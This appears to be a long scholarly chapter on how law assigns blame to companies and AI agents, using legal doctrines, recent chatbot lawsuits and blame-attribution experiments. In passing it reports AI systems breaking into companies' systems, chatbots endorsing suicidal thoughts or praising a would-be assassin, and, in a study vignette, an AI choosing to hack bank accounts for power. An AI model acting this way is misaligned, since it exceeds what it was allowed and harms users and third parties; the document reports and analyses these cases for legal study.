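Courts had to decide how to treat companies long before philosophers agreed on whether companies can be blamed. In civil cases, such as the pharmacy patient's claim for her losses, courts often rely on vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. Criminal law is harder to apply to companies, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. American and English judges have treated different people's states of mind as the company's, and legislators have since created offences that don't require any one person to be guilty.

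### Any employee will do

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Federal law required railways to publish their rates and charge what they published. The published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds, but two of the railway's traffic managers agreed to refund five cents so that a Detroit dealer wouldn't send his sugar by water. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each of six counts, and the railway $18,000 on each.

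The railway objected that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that employers already had to pay damages for what their agents did on the job, even against express orders, and that it was going "only a step farther". Its main reason was that laws against rebates had failed when only individuals faced punishment, because the railways kept the benefit. More recently, Pettit has made a similar argument that blaming a company gives shareholders a reason to supervise its managers.

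*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that prosecutors must still prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the crime, including the mental one. The employee must also have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

Under this approach, the law treats the company as having no mind of its own and attributes to it the mental state of whichever employee committed the crime, however junior. This makes some companies too easy to convict and others too hard. A company with excellent controls is guilty if one salesman pays a bribe to win it a contract. But if twenty employees are each slightly careless and none of them commits a crime, the company hasn't committed one either, even if their combined carelessness causes a disaster.

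### The directing mind

English judges looked only at the people at the top of a company when deciding whether it was liable. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A poster in a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones and didn't tell the manager, who recorded "all special offers O.K." without checking the shelf. A pensioner paid the full price and complained, and the magistrates fined Tesco £25.

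Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and Tesco had taken all reasonable care. The case therefore depended on whether the shop manager counted as Tesco, and the Lords held that he did not. Lord Reid explained that some people, normally the directors and perhaps other senior officers, act *as* the company rather than just for it, so their guilt is the company's own. A shop manager who takes orders from above is only the company's servant, and Tesco had three layers of supervisors between its shop managers and its board.

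The acquittal seems fair. Tesco had trained the manager, sent an inspector every week and issued detailed instructions, and the magistrates accepted that it had taken proper care. But the same test applied to crimes that require a guilty mind, where it also protected large companies that had been careless. The owner of a small firm is often present when something goes wrong, while the directors of a large one may never hear of it. The prosecution had warned the Lords that an owner would be less likely to face conviction the more remote he was from the shop. Six weeks after the judgment, an MP complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape liability by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister who answered thought the decision had not significantly weakened the Act.

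The test became even stricter in 2018, when the High Court held that not even Barclays' chief executive was the bank's directing mind for the deals in question, because he lacked full authority over them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* treats *Tesco* and the Barclays case as the law wherever no statute provides another way to hold a company liable.

The identification doctrine, as lawyers call this approach, also oversimplifies how companies make decisions. Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors as its brain and workers as its hands. But a board that votes separately on each condition for release can release a model that every director wanted to hold back. A prosecutor who examines each director separately may then find no guilty mind, even though the board's procedure was reckless.

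### Adding up what employees know

The First Circuit, an American appeals court, tried to deal with scattered knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a subpoena.

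The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let the jury convict it just for poor internal communications. The appeal court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance because of it.

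This rule treats a company's mind as the sum of its employees' minds. That describes a company's beliefs poorly, because employees can contradict one another and the company may never act on what they know. The rule makes more sense as a test of what a company could have found out.

Most serious crimes, however, require more than knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues imagine one employee who certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest, and another who knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, and on the collective view it knew the facts that made it false, but nobody lied. Courts have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intention.

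It is less clear how the Bank of New England came to be guilty of a *wilful* offence. The judge told the jury that it could find the bank wilful if an employee had acted wilfully, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Nyquist and colleagues read the appeal decision as relying on the first option, because a teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not reported McDonough, since he was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted that head teller and her colleague of aiding the bank's offence. Juries aren't always consistent, but the second option fits the verdicts better, and the First Circuit also thought the evidence could support it.

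Prosecutors now have little scope to rely on employees' collective knowledge. When they charged the Californian utility PG&E with wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules, they told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees together. The judge let the charges stand in 2015, but in 2016 told the trial jury that it had to find that a particular employee had acted wilfully. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Nyquist and colleagues warn that a company may still show guilty intent by deliberately keeping its departments apart.

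### Fault in the organisation itself

The idea of organisational indifference suggests a more direct approach, judging the company by how it was run. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does this for deaths. An organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what we can reasonably expect of the organisation in the circumstances. The jury may consider attitudes, policies and accepted practices that encouraged the failure. After a disaster like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, prosecutors would no longer have to start by finding a guilty individual.

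The Act still requires that the way senior management organised or managed the company's activities be a substantial element in the breach, although no senior manager has to be guilty of a crime. This may be one reason why most convictions under the Act have been of smaller firms, whose managers are close to the work. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings in 2011, had a handful of employees, and prosecutors could probably have held a firm of that size liable through its director under the old law.

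Australia's federal Criminal Code is broader in one respect, because it covers intention, knowledge and recklessness in general. Prosecutors can prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Corporate culture" includes practices and attitudes as well as written rules, so a company can't avoid liability by having a good written policy that everyone ignores.

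Laws that hold a company liable for its culture come closest to treating it as an agent in its own right. French would look for the company's decisions in its rules, and Tollefsen would look in its behaviour. The Australian definition of corporate culture allows for both. But prosecutors have seldom used these laws, perhaps because a company's culture is much harder to prove than what an employee wrote in an email.

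### Senior managers and failures to prevent

Parliament has also widened the group of people whose crimes can count as the company's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it while acting within his actual or apparent authority. The relevant section, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, defines a senior manager as someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. That could include a regional manager or the head of a division, who would rarely have been a directing mind under *Tesco*.

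The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has replaced this rule with one that covers every criminal offence, for conduct after 29 June 2026. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that, unlike the American rule, the new one doesn't require the manager to have intended to benefit the company. In theory, a company could be guilty of a fraud in which its own manager stole its money. Good procedures are not a defence either, as Hargreaves (2026) also stresses in *Section 250*. It is too early to say how the courts will apply the rule. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by May 2026. The law firm Travers Smith notes that the older identification doctrine survives alongside the new Act.

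A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence if an employee, or someone else acting on its behalf, commits a certain kind of crime and the company can't show that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it. Parliament introduced the first such offence for bribery in 2010, then added one for helping others to evade tax in 2017 and one for fraud in the 2023 Act. According to TLT's *CPS and SFO corporations must get their house in order*, the fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025 and applies only to large organisations, such as those with more than 250 employees and a turnover above £36 million.

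Failure-to-prevent offences describe more accurately what the company did wrong. If a salesman defrauds a customer, it is odd to say that a company with strict controls committed the fraud, but a company with no controls did fail to prevent it. Senior-manager attribution does not take these controls into account, so a careful company can be convicted because of one dishonest executive.

### When no employee made the decision

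Suppose that the pharmacy's AI agent sends the wrong dose and the patient dies. No employee chose the dose or knew about it. The techniques then give quite different results:

| Technique | What prosecutors must find | If only the AI agent chose the dose |
|---|---|---|
| US vicarious liability | An employee or other human agent who committed the crime | No crime, unless someone was criminally reckless in setting the agent up |
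| Identification | A guilty director or similar officer | The same, but the reckless person must be at the top |
| Collective knowledge | Employees who together knew the facts, and usually a guilty intention as well | What the AI agent registered doesn't count, because it isn't an employee |
| Senior-manager attribution | A guilty senior manager, whom the statute defines as "an individual" | An AI agent can't be the senior manager, even if it does a manager's job |
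| Failure to prevent fraud | A fraud by someone acting for the company | Doesn't apply to a wrong dose |
| UK corporate manslaughter | A gross breach to which senior management contributed substantially | The company can be guilty because of how it ran the service |
| Australian corporate culture | An act by an employee, agent or officer, and a culture that tolerated the offence | Unclear, because the act itself was the software's |

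Most of these techniques assume that a person committed the offence. They can still apply to an earlier human decision, such as a manager's choice to switch the agent on knowing that nobody had tested it on blood thinners. That may be enough if one manager was reckless, but it helps less if several people made small, separate decisions. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* reports Diamantis's warning that companies will become harder to hold liable as they transfer responsibility from employees to algorithms.

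Corporate manslaughter law deals best with decisions made by AI agents, because handing decisions to software is itself a way of organising a company's activities. If the directors allowed an AI agent to dispense dangerous drugs unchecked, the jury could consider that choice without asking who sent them. Even if the directors had let another AI agent design the whole service, that decision would still be part of how they managed the company.

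But the offence covers only deaths. If the patient recovered, prosecutors would probably have to use safety law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it an offence for an employer to expose the public to risks that it could reasonably have avoided. Prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty mind, or even that anyone was hurt. This makes a conviction easier to obtain, but the conviction shows less about how badly the company behaved.

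### Being liable without being to blame

More than a century of corporate convictions shows that courts can hold something other than a human being liable, fine it and enforce the fine. But the judges' reasons don't support the further conclusion that a company must be morally responsible, or that an AI model could be. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the railway's conviction because the rebate laws would otherwise have been unenforceable. In *Tesco*, Lord Reid said that the law attributes a personality to a company "by a fiction".

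Courts have also punished things that can't be to blame. In 1844, the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship, the *Malek Adhel*, because its captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners were innocent. The Court treated the ship itself as the offender, but nobody took this to mean that the ship was morally at fault.

One passage in the New York Central judgment does more to support corporate agency. The Court quoted the legal writer Bishop, who argued that if a corporation can level mountains, lay tracks and run trains, it can also intend to do so. His argument resembles List's indispensability argument for group agents. But it supports only the claim that companies have intentions, and having intentions isn't enough to make them fit for blame.

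The closest legal test to moral blame is probably the one for corporate manslaughter, because the jury has to compare the company's conduct with what we could reasonably expect of it. But the jury doesn't have to decide whether the company could tell right from wrong. A company so badly organised that it never considered safety would be easier to convict for that reason, but on List's conditions it might be unfit for blame. This difference is sensible because a court has to protect future ferry passengers, and it can do that without deciding whether the ferry company was a moral agent.

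A court could one day order an AI model to pay damages from a fund its developer had set aside, but that wouldn't show that the model deserved blame. The fact that no court can fine a model today also doesn't show that models lack moral judgment.

### Limited liability

Winning a case against a company is of little use if the company can't pay, because its debts are its own and shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. This holds even when one person owns nearly all the shares. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a bootmaker had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the rest. When the company failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay its debts.

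Limited liability encourages people to invest in risky businesses that they can't supervise closely, but it lets an owner keep the profits of a dangerous activity while leaving most of the losses to its victims. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, the defendant was a shareholder in ten companies, each of which owned two taxis and carried the minimum insurance. One of the taxis injured a pedestrian, who argued that the companies were really one business. New York's highest court held that the shareholder wasn't personally liable merely because the companies had little money and insurance.

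Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts are more willing to do this if the owners mixed the company's money with their own, ignored corporate formalities or used the company to commit fraud. In England, the Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), where Lord Sumption confined piercing to cases in which someone deliberately uses a company to evade an existing legal obligation. Putting a risky business into a separate company before any liability arises doesn't normally count as evasion.

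A company can therefore be a legal person without being a group agent. Suppose the pharmacy moves its AI agent into a subsidiary that has no staff and £1,000 in the bank, while the pharmacy's managers still make every decision. The subsidiary is legally a separate person. By List's test, however, it is hardly an agent, because it has no decision structure of its own, and the pharmacy is the agent to hold responsible.

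Courts can sometimes reach the same result without piercing the veil. A parent company that takes over running a subsidiary's operations may owe a duty of care directly to the people those operations affect, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019). The injured patient could then sue the pharmacy for its own negligence. Limited liability also doesn't protect the managers from claims over their own wrongs, though few could afford to pay for a lifetime of medical care.

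## How the law treats harm done by AI agents

Most rules for holding companies liable require a human wrongdoer, but an AI agent can do serious harm without one. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) therefore proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If the algorithm then caused harm, the company would be liable just as if a human employee had done the same thing.

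### Algorithms as employees

The two conditions, control and benefit, come from the reasons for holding employers liable. Diamantis (2020), in *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, argues that companies are liable for harm their staff cause because they control and benefit from what the staff do, and that both reasons apply to software. A company in control can prevent further injuries, and a company that takes the profits can fairly bear the losses. Either condition alone would make too many companies liable. For example, an office that relies on a search engine benefits from it greatly but cannot make it safer.

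Two deaths show why he thinks the law needs such a rule. In 2015, an assembly robot entered an area it wasn't supposed to and crushed a factory worker, Wanda Holbrook. A court dismissed the lawsuit over her death. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors never charged Uber, though they later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Under the employee test, Uber would have been the obvious defendant, because it designed and monitored the driving system, could switch it off and hoped to profit from it.

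The pharmacy whose AI agent sent a double dose chose the agent's tasks, can stop it at any time and saves the wages of the people who used to do the work. Under the test, it would clearly owe the patient compensation, because it would owe her compensation if a human assistant had carelessly sent the same parcel.

The developer is harder to classify. It trained the model and can retrain it or cut the pharmacy off, so in some ways it has more control than the pharmacy. But it may earn only a few pence from each order. Its benefit is substantial if we count its income from all its customers, but may not be if we count only its income from this pharmacy, and the test doesn't specify which to count. If we count all of it, the agent has two employers. There is precedent for this, as English courts have accepted since 2005 that two employers can both be vicariously liable for one worker's mistake.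 If the pharmacy had downloaded an openly released model, the developer would have no control over it and only the pharmacy would be the employer.

Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects that a human employee can depart from what the company designed, whereas an AI system is an extension of that design. She would treat the system as a structural part of the company. This suits software that a company builds for its own use, but not the pharmacy, which bought its model from someone else, or the biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, which nobody designed.

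A more serious difficulty is that employers are vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court needs a standard for judging the algorithm's conduct. A court can compare a pharmacy assistant's conduct with that of a careful assistant, but it has no similar comparison for an algorithm that places thousands of share orders a second, because no employee has ever done that job. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for any rule of this kind, such as good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of becoming law, and concludes that most of the available models fail them.

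### Risky agents without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that if AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape those laws by using a program in place of a person. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, whatever its actual state of mind. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. In general, they argue, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

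They argue that the law asks what people actually knew or intended mainly to protect human liberty. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, because otherwise people might be afraid to speak. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it from speaking.

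If a language model is asked to list a man's crimes and invents several, Ayres and Balkin would treat it as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. If one company pretrained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third offered it to the public, they would each owe a duty that depends on their role. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a similar claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler, partly because he hadn't shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

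Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite the claim that AI has no intentions as an example of "metaphysical denial". They think intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, so a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without finding that the system has a mind. Contract law already does something similar. When two companies' software agrees to a sale that no person has reviewed, the decision to deploy the software counts as the intention to be bound.

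The disagreement matters less than it seems, because both pairs of authors would ascribe intentions where the law needs them and hold people or companies liable. The argument from liberty would also hold if models had intentions in List's sense. A better objection is that the people behind a program do have liberty to protect. Ayres and Balkin would hold them liable for unreasonable behaviour even where the law normally requires proof that a human actor was reckless or acted knowingly or purposely. That seems fair when the penalty is compensation, but harsh when it is prison.

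The proposals differ most when everyone was careful. Under Diamantis's test, the pharmacy pays if a human assistant would have been careless to send that dose, no matter how well the pharmacy supervised its AI agent. Under a reasonable-care standard, a careful pharmacy owes nothing unless the court treats the agent as acting on the pharmacy's behalf, which Ayres and Balkin also allow.

### What courts have decided

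In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could pay full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he should have asked for it before travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though press reports attributed that argument to the airline itself. The tribunal rejected this position and treated the chatbot as part of the company's website. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, but few judges are likely to disagree with it.

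In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged "agent" is the company that developed the software, not the software itself. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment software. In 2024, a federal judge in California let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday, whose software allegedly did more than mechanically apply their criteria. In 2025, the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a developer can be liable for discrimination in hiring work that employers delegate to it, and courts need not decide what kind of thing the software is.

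In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, a Florida trial judge treated the chatbot as a product because her claims concerned specific design features, as the National Law Review explains. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

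OpenAI now faces the same question on a larger scale. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", and product liability doesn't traditionally apply to services. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October. In November, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

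Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a different kind of claim, that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing a woman's anti-seizure medication. The claim treats ChatGPT as a professional, although the woman's parents are suing OpenAI. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. These cases mostly concern what a chatbot said, but the courts' decisions will also affect AI agents that take actions.

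Criminal courts have been further from treating a machine as the offender. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. He later entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a human who encouraged him in this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the judge didn't consider whether the chatbot was culpable. The paper argues that convicting AI agents would be impractical. It proposes strict liability for users when the risks are commonly known, and for developers when the public is harmed.

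### Ruling out the machine as an excuse

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred the argument that the tribunal rejected in Moffatt. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Supporters of the bill (AB 316) at the University of San Diego (2025) compared such a defendant to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. They added that AI has no insurance or bank account to pay from.

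The change is smaller than it sounds, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence. An analysis for the California Legislature found that defendants had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs must also still prove every element of their claim.

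The final text of AB 316 also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which business groups had worried an earlier version would exclude. So the pharmacy's developer can't argue that the model chose the dose by itself, but the law doesn't automatically make the company liable. The developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen that choice, and in a negligence case this argument may work just as well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers can't foresee, which is the problem Matthias raised in 2004.

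The law firm Baker Botts contrasts AB 316 with Texas's AI law, which stresses intentional misconduct. Such a rule would do little to help the patient, since nobody intended her to take a double dose.

### Software as a product

The European Union has gone further by treating AI as a product. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when it is likely. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The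 manufacturer of Matthias's self-teaching lift could therefore no longer avoid liability on the grounds that the lift had learned the harmful behaviour.

Many of the harms discussed here fall outside the directive, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. The directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's airfare, Mobley's rejected applications or the losses of the companies whose systems Claude broke into. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some openly released models. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

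A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty caused what the AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year, so national law still governs such claims.

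The most direct American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). This treats the model as something that acts and makes the developer answer for it, much as an employer answers for staff. The companies that Claude broke into would clearly be third parties. A developer's own customer may not be one, so the pharmacy might have no claim for its losses even if its patient did.

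If the patient could rely on any of these rules, her task would vary a good deal:

| Rule | What the AI agent counts as | What she would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Diamantis's test | An employee of the pharmacy, and perhaps of the developer | A human assistant who sent that dose would have been liable |
| Ayres and Balkin's standard | A source of risk that people created | The developer or pharmacy failed to take reasonable care |
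| *Moffatt* | Part of the company that uses it | The pharmacy took too little care over what its agent told her |
| *Garcia* | A product | The developer's design was defective |
| AB 316 | Anything except the culprit | Whatever she had to show before |
| EU directive | A product | The software was defective and the defect injured her |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | An actor whose developer answers for it | The model's unintended action harmed her |

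### When agents from several developers interact

Each of these rules becomes harder to apply if the pharmacy's agent delegates the work. Suppose it asks one company's agent to read the prescription and another's to calculate the dose. The first reports a daily total, and the second treats that total as the amount in one tablet, to be taken twice a day, which doubles the dose. Each output might be reasonable by itself, and no person chose that combination of agents.

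Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that existing doctrines assume a simpler arrangement. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer selects the parts in advance, but here one agent selects the others as it works. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent, but the pharmacy may not know which agents took part. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but the patient must first show what each contributed, and the agents' exchanges are often unrecorded.

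AB 316 bars the autonomy defence for every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so her further objection, that it doesn't specify which company loses the defence, seems mistaken. But each company can still blame the others, and without records the patient can't tell which is right.

Srinivasan would require a log of every handover between agents, recording the instructions, the output and the developer. She would also require a standard way to identify each agent, and the US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. Logs would solve the problem if one agent had misread the prescription, but they wouldn't settle who should pay if the harm came from two individually reasonable outputs that were incompatible. For such cases, she suggests several possible rules, including a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless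 it can show otherwise. The patient would then at least know which developer to make a claim against first, though that developer may know no more about the other agents than the patient does.

### Legal personhood

The most radical solution would let victims sue the machine itself. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots "the status of electronic persons", which would make them responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Its other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In 2020, the Parliament reversed its position and declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

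In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing a company. Gervais and Nay argue that several states' laws already let an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If they are right, a ban on personhood doesn't stop an agent from acting through a company, which is itself a legal person.

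*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can assign separately. On this view, an AI agent could be sanctioned without having a vote or being conscious. The model is maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to defend the ship, the court can sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize the money of an AI agent that had outlived its owner, or "arrest" its software.

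Treating an agent like a ship is attractive because it would provide a defendant where there would otherwise be none. But an agent may have an empty account and copies on servers in several countries, whereas a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. Seizing the agent's funds would compensate victims only if it had enough, so the law would probably have to require a deposit or insurance before the agent started work. Someone would have to arrange that, and that person would usually be a better defendant than the agent.

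Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a related argument by Shruti Rajagopalan that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She observes that non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern corporation, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An autonomous agent may have no such officeholder, and giving it legal personality wouldn't supply one. It could even make matters worse if owners learned that they could avoid a lawsuit by making themselves hard to find.

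## How people divide blame between companies and machines

Developers have reason to care whom the public blames when an AI agent does harm, because a company can win in court and still lose customers. Researchers study this by giving people short stories and varying who does the harm. The older experiments mostly tested whether people would blame a machine at all, while those from 2025 and 2026 examine more closely how people divide blame between a machine and the humans around it.

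### A person, a company and a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States one of twelve versions of a story and asked them for ratings from 1 to 7. In the story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

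People blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions, though they thought its action just as wrong. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4%.

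Stuart and Kneer also asked about Jarvis's state of mind, since people might blame a robot because they think it has a guilty mind. Participants ascribed knowledge, and a desire to pollute, to all three kinds of agent to a similar degree. To test whether participants were speaking loosely, the researchers let them choose more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution. Participants didn't prefer these wordings for the robot any more than for the human. This suggests that they meant what they said, but it doesn't show that they think robots have inner lives, because they said the same about Jarvis Ltd., and few people think a company has experiences.

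Oddly, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone gets hurt, people look for a human who can answer for it. However, the experiment didn't ask about anyone except Jarvis, so it couldn't show whether they blamed a human instead. The effect was also barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

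### A robot pilot and its commander

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 participants from the United States, Japan and Germany about a second party as well. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system that can make its own decisions. The story is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thought that we typically "baulk" at holding machines morally responsible.

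People did not baulk. On average they rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, although in Japan the difference from the middle wasn't significant. They still held it less responsible than the human pilot. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.)

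Kneer and Christen conclude that people misplace blame onto robots and partly excuse the humans above them. The ratings fit the first claim, but the second needs qualifying. People held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. His rating is low only in comparison with that of a human pilot who commits the crime himself. That seems reasonable, since the general ordered an attack on a factory, not on the soldiers.

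On average, people assigned about the same responsibility to the pilot and commander together whether the pilot was a human or a machine. When the pilot was a machine, some of the responsibility seems to have shifted to the commander. This fits the philosopher John Danaher's 2016 prediction that people would still want someone to punish when nobody deserved it.

### Who chose the crime

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and this effect was no stronger for humans than for machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. People therefore seem to treat blame a little like a fixed sum, although it need not be one.

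*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story closer to the 2026 test intrusions. In the story, a user gives an AI system a task, and the system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party fully.

How people divided blame depended on who had chosen the crime. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, people gave the user a blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. Those scores were almost the same when the AI also set its own goal, because it wanted power.

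Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack. People gave the human a score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. The gap is wider than Meier and colleagues' results would suggest. Perhaps people hold a machine to the same rules as a human but think it is less free to break them.

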